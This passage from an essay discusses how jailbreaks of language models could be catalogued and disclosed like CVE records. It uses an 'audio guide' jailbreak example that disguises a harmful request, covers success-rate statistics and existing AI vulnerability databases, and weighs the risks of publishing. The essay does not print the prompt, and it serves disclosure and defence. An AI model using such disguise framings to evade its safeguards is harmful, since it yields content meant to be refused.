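CVE usually treats two flaws as separate if developers can fix them independently, but that test doesn't help much with model failures. Training Aster Large to resist the audio guide might also stop the thriller, or it might fail to stop even the same trick set in an aquarium. The only way to find out is to test it, and the result can differ between models.

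The best solution is to give each technique one entry, with a separate test result for each model. People could then say that one jailbreak affected three models from two developers, without having to decide whether to count it as one failure, two or three. Mann and Christey chose a similar middle level of detail for CVE entries.

The maintainers would still need a rule for deciding when a reworded prompt is a new technique. They could start by treating the museum and aquarium prompts as one technique, because both use an audio guide to disguise the request. Before relying on the rule, they should have several people sort the same prompts independently and publish how often those people agree.

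It would be a mistake to exclude Birch because the jailbreak worked only three times. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78.

An attacker with a script could easily make 50 attempts, so the entry should give the success rate and the number of attempts. A person should also check the three successes, since an AI judge could have mistaken harmless answers for harmful ones.

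### What counts as fixed?

For ordinary software, a CVE record often shows which releases are vulnerable by version number. The record that CIRCL reproduces for a prompt injection vulnerability in GitLab lists the affected versions as 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, along with two later ranges that end at 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. A customer can compare these ranges with the installed version to see whether to upgrade.

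The zero for Aster Large is much weaker evidence. If the jailbreak succeeded 3 per cent of the time, about one in 20 tests of 100 attempts would still show no successes. The updated Aster Large could therefore be about as vulnerable as Birch. The tester would need roughly 3,000 attempts without a success to rule out a success rate of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence.

The entry should at first be marked only "not reproduced in 100 attempts", with the date. Maintainers could change this to "fixed" once the developer has said what it changed and the tester has also tried reworded versions. The date matters because a company can alter a hosted model without renaming it, and outsiders may be unable to return to the old version. Maintainers must also be able to reopen an entry, since later training can undo a fix.

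When a fix is incomplete, the CVE rules let a CVE Numbering Authority either keep the existing number or treat the remaining problem as a new vulnerability. A jailbreak list should normally keep the number. Otherwise, every rewording that got past a new filter would get its own entry, and a developer that patched its models often could appear to have the most flaws.

### Existing and proposed databases

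Two existing databases partly serve this purpose. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), from the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, accepts submissions. It separates vulnerabilities from reports and allows several reports per vulnerability, which is close to what the audio-guide jailbreak requires. AVID also covers ethics and performance. One of its reports concerns a model that judged the sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country.

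The AI Incident Database separates incidents from "issues", which are harms that might happen. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is clearly an incident, because it has a date, a responsible company and a recipient. A laboratory test of the audio-guide jailbreak would not be an incident, though it might count as an issue. For misaligned behaviour outside the laboratory, an incident record is safer than a vulnerability record because it can describe what happened without specifying which flaw caused it.

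*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on how flaws are reported, before any database records them. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and better ways of passing a report to everyone it may affect. The finder of the audio-guide jailbreak could then fill in one form and have it reach both developers. Piao and colleagues found such legal protection in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and only 18 per cent of the others.

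The table compares these efforts with CVE. The sizes of AVID and the AI Incident Database come from Krawczyk and colleagues.

| List | Unit | What gets in | Size | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | A vulnerability in a product | Flaws that a CNA judges to be vulnerabilities and that are or will be public | More than 100,000 new records in 2026 | More than 500 CNAs, with US government funding |
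| AVID | A vulnerability, with any reports about it | Submissions on security, ethics or performance | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports | No vulnerability numbered after 2023; two reports in 2025 |
| AI Incident Database | An event, with any reports about it | Alleged harm or near-harm involving AI, after review by an editor | 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026 | Active; basic fields reliable, optional labels patchy |
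| AI-CWE (Fazelnia and colleagues) | A type of weakness | Weaknesses specific to AI | Four classes and a sample entry | A proposal |
| AI-CVE (Fazelnia and colleagues) | A vulnerability, possibly in several products | Records with 15 standard fields | One worked example | A proposal |
| Flaw reports (Longpre and colleagues) | A report of a flaw | Flaws in general-purpose AI | No central list | A proposal |

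AVID shows that a sensible structure is not enough. It has four times as many vulnerabilities as reports, so the feature that would be most useful for jailbreaks has hardly been used. The AI Incident Database has done much better, with 1,130 incidents in December 2024 and about 16 more a month over the next 15 months. Its editors have a steady supply of material because journalists already write about harm from AI. Nobody outside the AI companies produces a comparable supply of jailbreak reports with repeated tests on named model versions.

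A new list would probably need developers to contribute, as software suppliers do when they act as CNAs. But a developer that alone decided which jailbreaks of its models to list would have a reason to leave some out. The list could copy CVE's partial remedy of letting another organisation overrule a supplier that refuses to number a public flaw.

### Does a public entry spread the attack?

Publishing a software flaw helps attackers, but it also alerts customers to install a fix. With a hosted model, customers usually have nothing to install, and an attacker may only need to copy and paste a prompt. Publishing the full text of a working jailbreak therefore helps attackers more, and customers less, than publishing a typical CVE record.

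Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws on the CVE list, so publishing a flaw doesn't usually lead to attacks. But the share could be far higher for published jailbreaks, because exploiting a software flaw often takes skill and a suitable target, while using a prompt that works on a popular chatbot takes neither.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. If the tester told only Aster's developer about the audio guide, Birch's developer would not know to look for it. Outsiders couldn't check whether the update to Aster Large worked, and companies that use the models would have to rely on the developer's claim that it did.

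A developer can publish an identifier without publishing the details of the attack. OpenAI often reserves a CVE number early and shares it with the person who reported the flaw, but keeps the details confidential until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation. GitLab likewise requires a login to read the technical reports on its prompt injection flaw. This is more secretive than the CVE rules recommend, since they call for at least one link that anyone can open, but customers still learn what they need to do.

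A jailbreak list could go further and keep the prompts permanently restricted. The public entry would give the technique's name, the models, the dates and the success rates, and the maintainers would share the prompts only with affected developers and approved testers. CVE's rules would make this awkward because they require a public source with information about the specific flaw. That is another reason to keep jailbreaks on a separate list.

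Hiding the prompt works better for some jailbreaks than for others. An attacker who reads "audio guide" could write a version within minutes, whereas the name of a technique that took specialists months to develop might reveal very little. For simple tricks, the maintainers should delay the whole entry until the affected developers have had time to respond, with a fixed deadline so that developers can't postpone publication indefinitely. Delay protects almost nobody if the prompt is already circulating on public forums.

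Models whose weights anyone can download are the hardest case. Their developer can release a safer version but can't change the copies that people already have, so the jailbreak will keep working on those copies however long the maintainers wait to publish. A company that has built a product on the old version still needs a warning, since it can add its own filter or switch models. The best course is to publish the warning and withhold the prompt, even though some attackers will work out the prompt themselves.

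Researchers are more likely to publish failures carelessly when companies have no reporting channel. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in a product from one of the 96 companies without a channel can stay silent, look for an employee who might listen, or post it online. A list that accepted private reports would give that researcher a safer option, even if the company never replied.
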